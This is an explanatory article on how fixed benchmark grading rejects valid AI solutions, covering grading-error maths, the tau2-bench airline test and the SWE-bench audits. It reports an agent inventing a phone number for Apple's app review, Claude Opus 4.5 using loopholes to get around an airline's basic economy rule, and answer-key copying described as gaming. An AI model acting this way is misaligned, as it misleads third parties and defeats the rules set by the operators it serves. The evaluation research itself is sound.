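# Whether fixed evaluation criteria penalise genuine AI capability growth

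## What a fixed evaluation criterion is and how it can misjudge a system

Developers, researchers and governments learn what an AI system can do mainly by testing it. Such a test is called an evaluation, or a benchmark when many groups run it and compare scores. It consists of tasks and a rule for marking the results. The designers usually write that rule before any system takes the test, then apply it unchanged to every later system. A rule used this way is a fixed criterion. It makes scores easy to produce and compare, but it relies on the designers' guess about what success will look like, and a system more capable than they anticipated may succeed in some other way.

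Even a small task can involve many such guesses. Suppose an AI agent (a language model that operates software over many steps) receives a spreadsheet of a shop's sales and is asked for the total refunds in March. The test's designer calculates the total herself and uses her answer, 1,240.50, as the reference solution. She can require the agent's final answer to match "1240.50" character by character. She can also prescribe the method, such as opening the file, filtering by month and adding up the column, and limit the agent to, for example, the spreadsheet program and twenty steps, with no internet. She can require every run to be classed as "correct", "wrong" or "refused", which leaves no category for an agent that stops to ask whether March means the date of sale or the date of refund. Finally, she can fix the weights, with 80 points for the figure and 20 for a clear explanation. Real tests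 are much like this. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, outlines a customer-support test that checks the final state of the ticket, requires certain tool calls, caps the conversation at ten turns and has a model grade the agent's manner against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

The designer wants to know whether the agent can handle a small bookkeeping job. That ability is the construct, and the score stands in for it. Suppose one agent answers "£1,240.5". The sum is right, but the grader (the program, model or person that applies the criterion) fails it because the characters differ from the expected answer. This is a false rejection. A second agent adds up April's refunds by mistake and passes because they happen to come to the same sum, which is a false acceptance. A third finds the answer key in a neighbouring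 folder and copies it. This is gaming, which means raising the score by a route the designers meant to exclude, without doing the task. A fourth notices that the shop entered one refund of 50.00 twice, which the designer had missed. It removes the duplicate, reports 1,190.50 and explains why. This is an unanticipated valid solution, a way of meeting the task's purpose that the designer did not foresee but would accept on reflection. The grader still fails it, and passes agents that added the column without noticing the duplicate.

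According to Anthropic, agents regularly find valid approaches that designers did not anticipate, so its guide recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. An agent that wrote a short program where the designer expected spreadsheet formulas would then not be penalised for its method. The agent that removed the duplicate would still be marked wrong, because its output differs from the answer key. The copied answer would also still pass, since a copied figure is identical to a computed one.

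### Legitimate by whose intent

The phrase "would accept on reflection" doesn't specify whose reflection counts. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) remark that the verdict a designer intends is "already a choice". For example, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a success if the designer cares only about the final answer, but a false acceptance if she cares about sound reasoning.

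When an agent acts in the world, not only the evaluator but also the user it works for and the owner of any rule it runs into have a say in whether it succeeded. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iOS app and publish it in the App Store. Apple's review form required a telephone number. The agent had asked its operators about missing credentials earlier in the run, but this time it made up a number from those reserved for fictional use, and Apple approved the app. The run succeeded by the experiment's main criterion, publication, and a user who wanted an app in the store would have got one, but Apple presumably wanted a number that somebody would answer. The evaluators discovered that the number was made up only from the transcript,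 the full record of the run. They conceded that their instructions, which counted avoidable requests for help against the agent, may have encouraged it to make up the number.

In an airline-booking task that Anthropic mentions, by contrast, a workaround served the customer but failed the test as written. Even a single evaluator's requirements can conflict. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found tasks in its own suite where the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grading required exceeding it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. So anyone who claims that a test wrongly rejected something needs to specify whose standard they are using, and where the parties disagree, the false-rejection rate is also in dispute.

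### From grading errors to scores

Once someone has settled what counts as valid, the effect of grading errors is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of tasks that a system truly completes, r the share of its valid solutions that the grader rejects, and a the share of its invalid ones that the grader accepts. The observed score is then

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

The first term counts the valid solutions that the grader marks correct, and the second counts the failures that it also marks correct. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used this relation in 1978 to correct estimates from imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other language models.

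Rearranging gives s = a + (1 − a − r)p. If a and r are the same for every system, this is a straight line from a, for a system that can do nothing, to 1 − r, for a perfect one. Lee and colleagues work through a grader with a = 0.3 and r = 0.1. It overstates true rates below 0.75 and understates those above. A system with p = 0.50 scores 0.60 and one with p = 0.95 scores 0.87, so a real gap of 45 points shrinks to 27. The systems still rank in the correct order if a + r is less than 1. An evaluator who knows a and r, usually from a sample that people have graded by hand, can also recover the true rate using p = (s − a)/(1 − a − r).

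Suppose a grader accepts no invalid solutions (a = 0) but rejects 10% of valid ones (r = 0.10). A system that solves 70% of tasks (p = 0.70) then scores 0.63, and an improved system with p = 0.85 scores 0.765. The true gain of 15 points is measured as 13.5, and no system can score above 0.90. If the grader instead rejects 26% of the improved system's valid solutions, but still 10% of its predecessor's, the improved system scores 0.85 × 0.74, or about 0.63, and the scores show no gain. At a rejection rate of 30%, the improved system scores 0.595, which is lower than its predecessor's score.

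A fixed criterion penalises growth in the strict sense only if r, the rate at which it rejects valid work, rises with ability. Finding that a test rejects valid work is not enough to show this. One must also compare the rejection rates of weaker and stronger systems, and people who audit benchmarks seldom set out to collect them.

A constant r still does harm near the top of the scale, where false rejections make up most of the recorded failures. With r = 0.10, they account for about a fifth of recorded failures at p = 0.70 and about two thirds at p = 0.95. An evaluator who studies those failures to learn what the best systems cannot yet do is then mostly looking at the grader's mistakes. Saturation is a different problem, in which systems solve nearly every item and the test stops telling them apart. A saturated test gives no information about further growth, but it does not lower a system's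 score for improving. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models saturation with items that discriminate best when their difficulty is close to the ability of current systems.

### Whether false rejections rise with ability

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random grading errors, which affect valid solutions regardless of the question or the response, from systematic ones, which depend on some property such as the answer's format. Random errors give every system the same r, so only systematic errors can penalise growth. They can do so through task difficulty or the system's behaviour.

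A stronger system earns its additional successes on harder problems, where graders may be less reliable. In one study in the survey, a grader that worked without reference answers rejected 0.6% of the correct responses in the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% in the hardest. On a test made up half of easy problems and half of hard ones, with those two rejection rates, a system that solves 90% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half would have a true rate of 0.50 and score about 0.47. A system that solves 98% and 72% would have a true rate of 0.85 and score about 0.67. The overall share of correct responses rejected, r, would rise from 5% to 21%, and a true gain of 35 points would appear as a gain of about 20.

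The score still rose. If the rejection rate r on each problem stays the same, solving more problems cannot lower the total. In the worst case, the answer key for a problem is wrong, so r is 1 and solving it adds nothing to the score. The worked pair at 0.63 fits this case because all 15 points of true gain fall on problems where the grader rejects every valid answer. A gain in capability can lower the score only if the grader rejects more of the stronger system's valid solutions to the same problem, because the system has moved from solutions the designers foresaw to ones they did not, as the agent that removed the duplicate refund did.

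The best direct measurement comes from mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined three widely used programs that use hand-written rules to compare a model's answer with the key. On answers from a strong open model of the time, more than 99% of what the programs accepted was right, so a was close to zero. But they rejected about 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. They failed on equivalent expressions, such as 0.5π for 90° or "180 minutes" for "3 hours". One of the programs, run on answers from several models, recognised a smaller share of the correct answers as the models got stronger, down to an average of 92% for the two strongest, which worked through long chains of reasoning. The paper attributes this decline to difficulty, because the complex problems that only advanced models can solve have answers that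 the rules handle badly.

So r does rise with ability in at least one common type of test, but the effect is modest. Even if the program had rejected nothing from the weaker models, a rise in r to 8% would cancel only a gain from p = 0.78 to p = 0.85. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the "correct" labels came from another model, GPT-4o, although it agreed closely with people on a sample of 1,000.

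Language models used as graders can err in the opposite direction. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 grading models with 15 answering models and found that the graders recognised nearly all correct answers, and a still larger share as the answering models improved. But wrong answers passed more often when they came from strong models, because a strong model builds its early mistake into a coherent solution. In the formula, r falls and a rises with ability, so the grader inflates the stronger system's score.

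When a grader's error rates differ between two systems, the Rogan-Gladen correction can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of subject knowledge. Gemma 3 was truly ahead of Qwen 2.5 by 4.8 points, but two grading models put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Both graders were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both systems widened the false deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Two models are too few to tell whether ability or some habit of phrasing misled the graders.

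### Construct validity

The discussion so far has been about p, the true success rate on the task, which is rarely what the designer ultimately wants to know. The designer of the invented shop's refund task, for example, wanted to learn about bookkeeping ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. The concept comes from psychological testing, where examiners had to measure things like personality that no one can observe directly. The paper distinguishes the phenomenon, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

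False rejections are faults of the metric, but the task can also be at fault. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from major conferences. They found that 21.1% required answers in a format that may itself be hard to produce, so the score mixes formatting skill with the ability being tested. They also note that complicated instructions tend to hurt weaker models disproportionately. Keeping such requirements fixed exaggerates growth, because part of the later rise in scores comes only from following the instructions better. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

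Kapoor and colleagues argue that weak construct validity makes benchmarks both overstate and understate ability. Benchmarks overstate ability because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, because test questions leak into training data, and because a controlled environment leaves out the complications of real work. They understate ability because an agent may fail for incidental reasons, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of a website), a limit on requests, or a fragile interface. Evaluators who must run hundreds of tasks also cannot give an agent the budget or occasional human help it would need to show the most it can do.

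Most of these understatements are not false rejections. When a CAPTCHA stops an agent, the grader correctly records a failure on the task as set. The understatement arises because the task is an imperfect measure of the construct, which the formula for s doesn't capture. The argument rests on examples and includes no estimate of which error is larger on any given benchmark, but it does show that a flawed test doesn't necessarily hide progress.

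### Why designers freeze criteria at all

One reason to use a fixed criterion despite these problems, rather than judge each run on its merits, is cost. Anthropic describes graders written as code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but also as brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern. Most designers seem to accept that trade-off. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used nothing else. Another reason is that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the system should treat an awkward case, and a written test settles the matter before any result depends on it.

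Comparison over time is a stronger reason to keep a criterion fixed. This year's scores can be compared with last year's only if both systems were judged by the same rule. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho's view that such shared targets were the "secret sauce" of half a century of progress in machine learning. They acknowledge that their own proposed alternative, a few long real-world tasks that people assess by reading the logs, gives up most of that comparability. They also note that benchmarks are awkward to repair because many flaws come to light only when a more capable model finds a shortcut or an edge case that the designers had not imagined. By then older systems have been scored under the old rule, so whoever fixes the benchmark must rerun them all or lose comparability with the earlier results.

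The remaining reason to fix a criterion in advance is honesty. An evaluator who decides which failures were unfair after seeing the results can nearly always find grounds for a revision that favours the system she hoped would win. Fiedler gives a statistical version of this warning: when diagnostics show that a grader is unreliable, evaluators should weaken the claim and never pick the correction that yields the most favourable number.

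## An airline customer-service test that marked a workaround as a failure

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that the model had lost points on an airline customer-service test by helping customers in a way the test's designers had not foreseen. Anthropic then corrected the test, and Opus 4.5's score rose more than those of two older Claude models. The corrections invite suspicion because Anthropic's own model had lost points on the test, but outside auditors have also found the test faulty.

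### How the test works

The test is the airline section of τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In each task, two language models converse. One plays the customer, following a written scenario that sets out what the customer wants and knows. The other is the agent under test. It receives the airline's policy as text and twelve tools, six for looking things up in the booking database and six for changing it, for instance by cancelling a reservation. The airline is invented, with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The section has 50 tasks and comes from an earlier benchmark, τ-bench.

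For each airline task, an annotator wrote down the tool calls that a correct agent would make. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one those calls would have produced. It can also check whether the agent gave the customer a required piece of information. If the annotator decided that the agent should refuse, the database must be unchanged, so an agent that alters the booking fails even if the customer is satisfied.

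The grader thus mainly checks the result rather than the steps, as Anthropic's guide recommends, but it accepts only one result. The telephone section is more permissive because its grader tests a condition, such as whether the customer's mobile data works at the end, and passes any steps that meet it. That approach suits an airline less well, because much of the agent's job is to avoid actions the policy forbids.

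### Two ways round the basic economy rule

Basic economy is the airline's most restricted fare, and its policy states, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." In the relevant tasks, a customer with such a ticket asks for different flights, and the correct response in the answer key is to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that the model instead found two ways to give customers what they wanted. One was to cancel the reservation and make a new booking for the desired date, on the reasoning that this was not a modification. The other was to move the customer to a higher cabin and then change the flights, since the ban covers only basic economy.

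Whether the policy's wording allows an agent to cancel and rebook depends on the customer. The policy permits cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, it is a business flight, or travel insurance covers the reason. An agent that cancels and rebooks for a customer who meets any of these conditions has followed the wording, but cancelling for a customer who meets none looks like a breach. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, the travel-technology company Amadeus's audit of the benchmark, Cao (2026) points out that even this is debatable. The policy elsewhere describes insurance as a route to a refund, so the four conditions may limit only refunds. GPT-5 took both positions in different runs of the same task. The booking tools carry out a cancellation without checking whether the customer qualifies, so they don't settle the question.

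The purpose of the ban is harder to establish, since the policy doesn't state it. Presumably customers who buy a restricted fare give up flexibility in return for a lower price. If so, a customer who is allowed to cancel costs the airline little by cancelling and buying another ticket, while one who isn't allowed to cancel would get flexibility she didn't pay for. The designers can't have regarded every such rebooking as evasion, because an illustration published with the original τ-bench shows an agent refusing to change a basic economy flight and then proposing to cancel and rebook.

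The upgrade route depends on another sentence in the policy: "All reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights." The last four words could mean that a customer may change cabin only if the flights stay the same, or that a customer can change cabin without also having to change flights. Cao notes that the upgrade complies even on the stricter reading, because the flights do stay the same at that step. The agent may then change the flights if the upgraded ticket counts as an economy ticket, but not if it keeps the restrictions of the original fare, and the policy doesn't specify which applies.

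The upgrade is easier to defend than the rebooking if both are judged by the purpose of the ban. A customer who pays the difference for a higher cabin has bought the flexibility that the restricted fare lacked, and Opus 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the route "would cost more money". That would satisfy an airline that wanted customers to pay for changes, but not one that wanted these bookings to stay fixed, perhaps to plan its seats. The system card also describes a variant in which the agent moves the customer back down to the cheaper cabin after changing the flights. If the airline then refunds the difference, the customer has changed a basic economy ticket at no lasting cost, and it is hard to think of a purpose for the ban that this would respect.

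### What the corrected scores show

Anthropic made a new version of the airline section that addressed the loopholes and other faults in the tasks and grading. Its system card gives three models' scores on both versions.

| Model | Original | Corrected | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

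On the original version, Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by 0.1 points and Opus 4.1 by 7.1. On the corrected version, it leads them by 10.4 and 9.9, and Opus 4.1 moves half a point ahead of Sonnet 4.5. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two points, so leads of 0.1 and 0.5 are too small to be meaningful. But Opus 4.5 went from a tie with Sonnet 4.5 to a lead of about five tasks. Anyone with only the original scores would have concluded that the new model was no better than Sonnet 4.5 at this kind of work.

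If the corrected scores are the true success rates and the original grader accepted no invalid work, then it rejected about 20% of Opus 4.5's valid solutions, 10% of Sonnet 4.5's and 19% of Opus 4.1's. These figures are rough because the corrections changed some tasks as well as their grading, but they suggest that ability was not the main cause of the rejections. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 scored almost the same on the corrected version, yet the original grader rejected about twice the share of Opus 4.1's valid solutions.

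The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from accepting the workaround, because the corrections fixed several faults at once and Anthropic published no breakdown. Cao's audit identifies three airline tasks that an agent could fail by cancelling and rebooking, or by upgrading first. Failing all three would lower an agent's score by six points, about a third of what Opus 4.5 gained. But the audit relied on runs of other models, and Opus 4.5 may have found a way round the rule on other tasks too.

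Anthropic wrote the corrections itself, tested its own models on them, and found that its newest model gained most. It also had a part in regrading CORE-Bench, another agent test on which Opus 4.5 at first did badly. In its favour, the company published the original scores next to the corrected ones, submitted its fixes to the benchmark's creators, and advised against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies. Other developers' scores would be hard to compare with these anyway, because Anthropic used Opus 4.1 to play the customer and added instructions to steer Claude away from its known failings on the test.

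### Whether stronger models lose more

Cao's audit is the closest thing to an independent check on whether the faults penalise stronger models more. It covers the 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, with four runs each by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Cao first read the policies for gaps that would let a competent agent justify more than one action, and found 15 in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Cao then looked for tasks where such a gap had affected the result, and found seven, all in the airline section.

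GPT-5 scored highest of the three models on the 43 other airline tasks (64.5%, against 48.3% for Kimi and 40.7% for Mistral) but lowest on the seven affected tasks (32.1%, against 42.9% for Kimi and 35.7% for Mistral). If the affected tasks were just harder, one would expect the strongest model to still score highest on them. Leaving them out raises GPT-5's overall score by 4.5 points and the other two models' scores by less than one point each, which widens GPT-5's lead over Kimi from 12.5 points to 16.2.

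The individual runs suggest that something other than greater capability explains GPT-5's failures on this test. GPT-5 failed 19 of its 28 runs on the affected tasks, and eight of those failures were over compensation for delayed flights, not clever workarounds. The policy lets an agent offer a travel certificate to a customer who complains of a delay and wants to change or cancel, "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 took this to mean that a customer who keeps her booking gets no certificate, but the annotator had decided that she does. In seven of the eight runs, GPT-5 withheld the certificate and failed. In the other, it changed the customer's flights first to satisfy the condition, then issued a certificate for exactly the $150 in the answer key, but still failed because the flight change had altered the database.

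GPT-5 lost points partly for reading the rules strictly, and Opus 4.5 lost them for reading the rules in the customer's favour, but both disagreed with an annotator about an unclear sentence. Finding the upgrade route does not seem to require unusual ability. On one task, all three models that Cao examined identified it, and Kimi declined to use it because it thought the ban still applied after an upgrade. An agent that refuses may therefore have seen the workaround and rejected it. With three models and seven tasks, the evidence can't show that rejection generally rises with ability, but it does show that an ambiguous policy can hide one model's lead over another.

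### Good service or evasion

Anthropic's customer announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" and says the benchmark recorded a failure only because nobody had anticipated this way of helping. Anthropic's January 2026 guide to evaluations also says the model found a better solution for the user. The system card instead describes the model as exploiting loopholes to reach an outcome that the policy "was designed to prevent", and refers to a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions.

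The two documents give the same account of what happened, and each acknowledges the other view. In the announcement, Anthropic grants that clever ways around a constraint could in other contexts count as reward hacking, which means satisfying the literal terms of an objective while defeating its point. The system card credits the model with close reading and with what it takes to be empathy. When one simulated customer needed to move a flight after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". The documents differ in whether they apply the customer's standard or the airline's. The customer got the flight she needed at a price she could accept or decline, but if the airline meant what the system card supposes, its own agent helped her get around its rule.

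Defenders of the model can point out that it did not game the test, since the workaround lowered its score. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a blog review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz judges the behaviour acceptable unless someone has told the agent to follow the spirit of the rules. He calls it "munchkining", a term from role-playing games for squeezing every advantage out of the rules as written. He would expect a human agent who noticed the workaround to offer it, and reports that airline staff have done so for him. He thinks an airline that dislikes the result should rewrite the rule.

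His comparison with human staff is weak because of the difference in scale. An occasional favour from an employee costs the airline little, but software that offered the same favour on every call would in effect abolish the restriction. The benchmark's purpose also weakens the defence, since Sierra designed it to test whether agents can help customers while following a company's policy consistently. If cheating depends on what the evaluator meant to test, as it does for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, then helping the customer does not excuse breaking the policy, and the workaround is a valid solution only if it complied.

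Mowshowitz put the case to several other models, and their answers did not settle it. Opus's answer leaned towards helping the customer, while those from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 favoured the airline. The exercise was informal, but its result fits Cao's finding that capable models interpret the same sentence differently.

### Where the fault lay

When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it aimed to prevent any path to a modification, not only a direct one, Opus 4.5 stopped using the loopholes. Its failures on the original tasks were therefore poor evidence that it would disregard a company's rules. They came at least partly from a policy that left out what the grader was checking. The system card does not give the number of runs behind this finding, or how often the behaviour occurred before the change.

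One could reply that a test might reasonably measure whether an agent can infer what a rule is for, since a good employee doesn't need everything spelled out. *PolicyBank* (2026) builds on a version of this idea by treating the answer key as the company's real requirement and the written policy as a flawed statement of it. It then follows each problematic task with related ones to see whether an agent can revise its understanding. An agent taking τ²-bench doesn't get that second chance. Cao adds that policies written for human staff rely on things the agent lacks, such as knowledge of how the company works and a supervisor to ask.

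The answer keys are stronger evidence against the test. Expecting agents to infer the airline's intent is fair only if the keys reflect one consistent intent, and on the upgrade route they did not. In Task 32, a customer wants to swap a basic economy itinerary for a nonstop flight and is willing to pay for an upgrade if necessary. The key required the agent to upgrade him and then change the flight. In Task 45, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund, then for a change of date. The key required the agent to refuse, and GPT-5 and Kimi each failed a run by taking the upgrade route. Perhaps the annotator thought an agent should use the route only for a customer who is already open to upgrading, but the policy contains no such distinction. Anthropic's guide suggests that a task is good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it, and two experts reading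 this policy could easily disagree about Task 45.

The retail section shows one way to avoid the problem. Its policy also has gaps, but after an agent modifies an order, the software gives the order a new status that blocks further changes. Agents therefore couldn't use unclear wording to reach a disputed outcome, and Cao found no affected tasks. The airline's rules for cancellation and compensation depend on so many facts about the fare, insurance and customer's membership that the designers left the agent to enforce them. Cao suggests that loopholes distort scores when a policy is too complicated to build into the tools, but with only two sections to compare, this remains a hypothesis.

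### Repairs by other groups

Researchers at Princeton University, who run a public leaderboard for AI agents, found faults in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline set of the older τ-bench, and their main results now use only the other 26. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the set lists the faults, which include keys with wrong passenger details, vague task descriptions, and past dates that make the requested action impossible. Some keys contradicted the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy did not allow it, so they failed agents that obeyed the policy and passed agents that broke it.

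The 26 remaining tasks still separate systems well, with scores from 32.1% to 83.1% among the 13 agents on the leaderboard. But each task now counts for nearly four percentage points, and without the ambiguous tasks, the test measures less of how agents handle unclear rules, which are common in real customer-service work. Amazon has also published another corrected version, based on τ²-bench, so two airline scores from this family of benchmarks may come from quite different sets of tasks.

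Sierra released its own revision, τ³-bench, in March 2026. Cao compared it with the earlier files and found changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that the audit had flagged. The revised keys for the compensation tasks no longer award a certificate to a customer who keeps her booking. GPT-5 had understood the rule the same way, but the earlier grader had rejected its answer.

The revised test changes the customers' instructions in the tasks involving the upgrade route. Ivan Rossi now asks for the upgrade and the flight change as separate steps, and the answer key still grants both. The customer in Task 45 now refuses to upgrade under any circumstances, so the agent can't offer that route and refusal remains the expected answer. Cao describes these as opposite answers to the same question, but they are compatible if the policy permits the upgrade route and the customer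 in Task 45 doesn't want it. On that reading, Sierra now accepts the view in Anthropic's announcement, at least for customers who ask. The revision also makes cancelling and rebooking the expected answer in Task 29, where a customer wants to fly to a different New York airport.

Sierra did not change the airline policy itself. Cao would add a sentence telling agents not to propose an upgrade as a way round a restriction unless the customer explicitly requests it. That would fit both revised tasks. Anthropic tried wording that rules out every path to a modification, which would make the answer key for Task 32 wrong. Until Sierra chooses between such rules, anyone writing a new task about a basic economy customer who is willing to upgrade will have to guess what the airline wants, as the first annotator did.

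## Coding tests that reject working solutions: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The best-known tests of coding agents use checks that programmers wrote to confirm that one particular repair worked. Unlike the annotator's expected results in the airline test, these checks weren't written to grade agents, and an agent that repairs the same fault differently can fail. In two audits, OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, concluded that this happens often enough to distort the scores, although other researchers have found that the tests also pass many wrong solutions.

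### How the hidden tests grade a fix

SWE-bench dates from 2023. Each task is based on a real issue (a bug report or feature request) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must edit the code. A grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the agent has solved the issue. Those in the second pass both before and after the developers' fix, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

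The tests for an issue come from the same pull request (the bundle of changes a programmer submits for approval) as the human fix. Whoever wrote them knew how that fix worked and had no reason to allow for other fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of an issue reporting that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores a setting called "copy". The project's developers decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test requires a warning in the exact words they had agreed on in a discussion the agent can't read. An agent that made the setting work would fail.

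To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three reviewing each. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one developer thought the tests might mark valid solutions as wrong. OpenAI dropped every task that drew a serious complaint from any reviewer, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks could explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

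### Narrow tests and wide tests

Some faulty tasks survived the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one called pylint-4551. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, and the issue to be fixed is that the tool ignores type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix adds a function named `get_annotation`. The issue description never mentions this name, but the test file imports it. If an agent gives its function a different name, the import fails and the tests can't run, even if the diagram is correct. OpenAI calls a test narrow when it enforces such implementation details.

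A wide test checks for functionality that the task's description leaves out. The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The task describes only one fault, which is that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The human pull request fixed this and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

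Both cases are false rejections if solutions are judged against the issue as the agent received it. The project's maintainers might want more than the issue asks for, but they would have to tell the agent.

### The February 2026 audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI judged 59.4% of the 138 problems to be flawed, with narrow tests in 35.5%, wide tests in 18.8% and other faults in 5.1%.

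That makes about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If no agent could pass any of these flawed problems, no score could exceed 83.6%, and the best score was already within three points of that. The leading agent failed about 96 problems, so only about 14 of those would have been problems a better agent could pass. The score formula predicts this shrinking room for improvement near the top of the scale, which would explain why progress seemed to stall.

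The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems on which a model had struggled. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that such a sample shows how tests go wrong but not how common the faults are overall. The 16% figure isn't a complete count either, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, which o3 solved consistently. A test that accepts one model's fix may still reject a different valid one.

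### Passing a flawed test from memory

The 83.6% ceiling was not a strict limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and an Anthropic model has since scored 93.9% on the benchmark. That model failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 flawed ones.

A model can pass a flawed problem if it saw the answer in training. The tests for django-14725, a task from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's work on the task included the correct detail that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. SWE-bench takes its problems from public projects, and many model developers train on those projects' code and release notes. Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in training data.

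To see how widespread it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark, using various prompts over 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the human fixes or problem descriptions in detail. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact lines that one fix had changed when given only the problem's identifier.

Contamination can raise scores on any test, but it helps more when the test is narrow. Suppose one agent solves the Django problem by adding a sound parameter but gives it a name other than `edit_only`, while a second agent remembers that name from the release notes. Only the second agent passes, so a developer that kept Django's history out of its training data could see its model score lower than a less capable rival.

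OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. It gives striking examples of recall and reports that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. GPT-5 could also see the human fix while it questioned the other models, although OpenAI used a separate model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

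### Broken tasks that models passed

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that each task pairs the problem statement with a list of requirements and new interfaces. This list should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`, but the hidden tests still come from the original human fix.

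In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1% of all 731). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

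OpenAI now called narrow tests "overly strict" and traced the problem of wide tests to underspecified prompts. It also described two other faults. A misleading prompt points the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a case in which the instructions called for one space and the test expected two. A low-coverage test checks too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.

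Yet the best models' scores on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks if 200 are broken, and at least 105 if 249 are. Some evaluators deliberately make tests impossible so that a pass reveals cheating. Passes on these broken tasks don't necessarily show cheating, because "broken" covers several faults and a model could have passed such tasks in more than one way.

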